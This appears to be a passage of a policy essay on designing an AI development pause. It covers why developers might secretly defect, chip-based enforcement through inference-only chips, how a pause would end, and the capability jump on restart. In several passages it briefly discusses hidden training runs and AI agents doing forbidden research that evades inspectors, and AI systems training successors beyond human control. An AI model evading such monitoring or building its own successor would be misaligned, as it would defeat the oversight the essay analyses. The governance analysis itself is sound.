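One compromise would let the evaluators order only a short halt, on grounds listed in the charter and with written reasons, and leave any extension to a different body. A mistaken halt would then last days instead of months, and a company that captured one body could not use it to keep a rival shut down. Neither limit would help if the evaluators were too friendly with a developer to stop it. Requiring the evaluators to publish dissents would give outsiders a better chance of noticing such favoritism.

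## Who must stop, and how the pause would end

A trader cannot disobey a market-wide halt, because an order becomes a trade only when an exchange or broker matches it with another order, and none of them may do so during a halt. The halt takes effect within seconds, and everyone can see it. Fifteen minutes later investors hold the same shares as before, so nobody has fallen behind a competitor by stopping. A small gap in coverage, like the extra minute of futures trading in March 2020, can hardly give anyone a lasting advantage in so short a time.

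AI developers could disobey a pause. They train models in data centers that they own or rent, so no exchange can halt training the way a stock exchange halts trading. Anthropic warned in a June post, quoted by Quartz (2026), that training uses general-purpose equipment and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continued while others paused could take the lead.

Even a publicly announced pause can be hard to confirm, as with Anthropic's November delay. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

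### Who would have to take part

The SEC has authority over every US stock exchange, but a US law on AI would not bind developers in China. A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai read Anthropic's June post as implying that a pause would need both the United States and China.

Another reader of the LessWrong post put numbers on the argument against stopping alone. Suppose a developer thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the developer moves quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. But every developer can see itself as the careful one and use the same calculation to justify continuing.

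A shared rule would remove that excuse only if it covered everyone who mattered. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported Amodei's argument that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, which is why he wants a federal law. OpenAI's statement, published the same day, relies on standards agreed between developers. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the statement does not explain what would happen to a company that broke them.

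### What a pause would cost the leader

If one rival kept working at full speed while everyone else stopped for 90 days, a three-month lead over that rival would disappear. The lead over Chinese models, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months, would shrink by a quarter to a half. His proposed waiting period would shorten the lead by less, because other work could continue.

This arithmetic assumes that the rival does not depend on the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top US companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. That should put the US companies about 13 months ahead, yet Chinese models trail by only about seven months on average. The institute attributes roughly six and a half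 months of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would have less to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point and adds that the algorithms available to steal would be less advanced. The estimate also implies that giving up compute would shorten the US lead by less than one might expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if they account for a 13-month lead, each adds a little over three months. US developers who gave up half their compute would lose about that much of their lead.

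ChinaTalk therefore concludes that slowing down would shrink the American lead but not necessarily erase it. The evidence on distillation is thin, though, and distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic says early signs suggest that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, Chinese developers should fall further behind, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow them. Once a rival catches up, it also has to make its own advances, and nobody knows how fast it would go.

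A pause called later could leave less time before others catch up. Suppose a rival needs six months at today's speed to reach the leading developer's current level. If AI tools double everyone's speed, the rival can close that gap in three months, so a 90-day pause would use up the whole lead instead of half of it. METR has estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so this worry is more than theoretical.

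Some losses would also be hard to undo. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse and distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, as difficult to reverse.

Waiting to pause need not shrink the American lead if the United States tightens its export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement would increase the gap between American and Chinese compute from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 the gap would be 17-fold if China's chip industry grew slowly and 5-fold if it grew quickly. Under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent American compute, the gap would fall from a peak of 7-fold in 2027 to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030. The size of the lead at a later pause would therefore depend on American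 enforcement as well as on the growth of China's chip industry.

### Chips as a possible exchange

The chip industry may be the nearest equivalent to an exchange, because every large training run needs products from a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, lists them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. Governments could monitor these companies or, in the worst case, order them to stop.

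In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposes using this bottleneck for what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian of the University of California, Berkeley, described the plan in an interview with the magazine Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run an existing model but restrict the operations that training requires. Governments would retire the older chips as replacements arrived.

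Chipmakers could go further and build an approved model's weights into the chip. Such chips already exist, but they have limited appeal to buyers because new models soon replace old ones. Three of the proposers argue in Mint that a pause would make the chips a better investment. An AI system also could not train its successor on inference-only chips, so the restriction would work even if people had lost control of the system.

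The plan would take effect far more slowly than a trading halt. Until factories had made enough inference-only chips, inspectors would have to check that existing chips were not being used for training. Fithian thinks they could, because a secret training run would have to be enormous. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Anyone hiding a larger run would have to pretend for months that the chips were being used for something else.

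Fithian also expects governments to find most existing chips, since expensive equipment leaves a long trail of sales and tax records. But records of who bought a chip may not show who uses it. On 23 November the US Commerce Department restricted trade with seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group notes that Chinese developers could also rent American chips in overseas data centers until a rule change that month. *The Closing Window* considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold.

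Inspectors might still miss research that needs much less hardware than a frontier training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks work only on chips that inspectors can monitor, so researchers at a secret data center could develop and use better training methods. Running AI agents takes relatively few chips, and preventing agents from doing forbidden research would require monitoring almost every relevant cluster. As training becomes more efficient, a secret project would need less hardware. Today nobody can build a hidden factory for frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, but simpler factories might eventually be enough.

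The hardwired pause proposal concedes several of these points. It says that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of chips, that American and Chinese leaders may lack patience, and that the companies whose models won approval could become monopolists unless regulators restrained them. Fithian admits that the verification tools are unfinished. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness, though he expects that to change if AI-enabled attacks cripple important infrastructure.

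One proposed answer to cheating is that governments would be playing a repeated game, in which a country that broke the agreement would gain for a while and then lose the benefits of future cooperation. This deters cheating only if the country would still value that cooperation later. Rhodium Group describes an unresolved dispute over whether AI that can build its own successor would give the leader a decisive advantage or one that emerged gradually. A government might cheat once and not care about later punishment if the advantage were decisive, whereas a gradual one would give other countries time to notice and respond.

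A hardwired pause would be difficult to start on short notice. Chips with built-in limits would resemble a circuit breaker more closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could shut down a large cluster when it exceeded a set amount of computation. One author belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The paper acknowledges that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use.

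### A clock, a milestone or a judgment

Whoever designs a pause must also decide what ends it. A pause can end after a fixed time, when developers pass a test, or when a named body is satisfied that it should end.

If a pause has a fixed length, rivals can tell when it ends without trusting one another, and each company knows when it can use its chips again. But the danger may remain when the pause ends, as it would have after OpenAI's September halt if the company had only waited. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a 90-day pause would provide less than an eighth of the time needed for them.

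A milestone makes the restart depend on progress on the problem itself, as in OpenAI's proposal that developers first show they can monitor their models. NDTV Profit reported that Altman suggested the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own abilities grew. Researchers may never reach such a milestone, and OpenAI accepted that possibility in its November statement, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. An impossible milestone would have the same effect as a ban, so a company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips would have a strong incentive to argue for an easier test.

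It also matters whether each developer has to reach the milestone separately. If a company could restart as soon as it passed, safety work would bring a commercial reward, but companies still working on the problem would fall behind. If everyone had to wait for the slowest, a developer that was behind could gain by delaying. Alternatively, everyone could restart once any developer had solved the problem and shared the solution. That would speed up the restart, but companies might leave the expensive research to others.

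Letting officials decide when a pause ends is more flexible, as when the FDA let some gene therapy trials continue in 2003 for patients with no alternative. But it also exposes those officials to pressure from companies and politicians. InfoCom reports that President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, and an official deciding whether to extend a pause would hear that argument often. After a serious accident, officials would face the opposite pressure and might keep a pause going long after developers had fixed the cause.

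Regulators in different countries can also reach different judgments, as when the FDA let AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial resume almost six weeks after Britain did. If two governments ended an AI pause that far apart, developers in the country that resumed first would gain a valuable head start.

An agreement could combine the three conditions by setting a minimum period, a milestone and an outside body to judge whether developers had reached it. The drafters would also have to decide what happens if that body cannot agree. Stock trading resumes unless a new fall stops it, while a clinical hold stays in place until the FDA lifts it. If development resumed by default, a government that wanted to restart could block agreement until the deadline passed. If the pause continued by default, one government could prolong it indefinitely, which might discourage others from joining. Continuing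 the pause is the safer default where a mistaken restart could do permanent damage, but it makes the agreement harder to negotiate.

### The rush after a pause

A reopening auction can release all the orders stored during a market halt at once because a single price can balance buyers against sellers. Better training methods, new chips and larger datasets developed during an AI pause would not offset one another in this way, and all of them would add to the capability of the first model trained afterwards.

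The size of the jump would depend on what continues during the pause. Suppose that each year a developer's available compute doubles and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. The table shows how much more powerful the first training run after the pause would be than the last one before it, counting both gains as extra compute.

| Length of pause | Chips and methods both keep improving | Only methods keep improving |
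|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 10 years | About 1 million times | 1,024 times |

Without a pause, developers would make the same gains through a series of models and could study each one for new dangers. After a long pause, they might skip the intermediate models. A 90-day pause hardly creates this problem. In a ten-year pause, stopping the growth in training chips would remove most of the jump, but a thousandfold gain from better methods could remain. Methods would probably improve more slowly if researchers could not test them on large runs, so the gain might be much smaller. According to the hardwired pause proposal, how long the pause could last depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

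Some of what builds up during a pause could make the restart safer. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, argue that a slowdown should move people and compute out of the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. Those resources would go toward spreading existing AI through the economy, controlling AI models, and building defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The defenses would then be better by the time development resumed. This depends on companies moving their staff and not just waiting, and Fist and Khan leave open whether the government should influence how companies use the freed resources.

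Staggering the restart could recover some of the missing steps. If companies restarted one at a time, the first would gain a lead, and even a month would matter among developers only a few months apart. Letting everyone restart on the same day, but with a limit on the size of their training runs, would be fairer. If the limit began at the level before the pause and doubled every month, a 16-fold backlog would take four months to release and a 1,024-fold backlog ten months. Evaluators could test the new models before each increase.

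OpenAI did something similar internally in August, when it used smaller reinforcement learning runs to check its safeguards before restarting the largest one. Applying the schedule across the industry would create a lot of work for evaluators, and the METR team embedded at Anthropic has only six members. The steps would also need to suit the size of the backlog. In August 2015, the price limits in reopening auctions were so narrow that trading in many funds paused again. If each permitted increase were tiny compared with what developers could already do, they would keep reaching the limit and have more reason to evade it.

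Regulators would have to adjust the limit as training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing this by tracking how much compute models need to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. Inspectors would also have to keep monitoring chips after the pause formally ended, because a developer that ignored the schedule could use its whole backlog at once.
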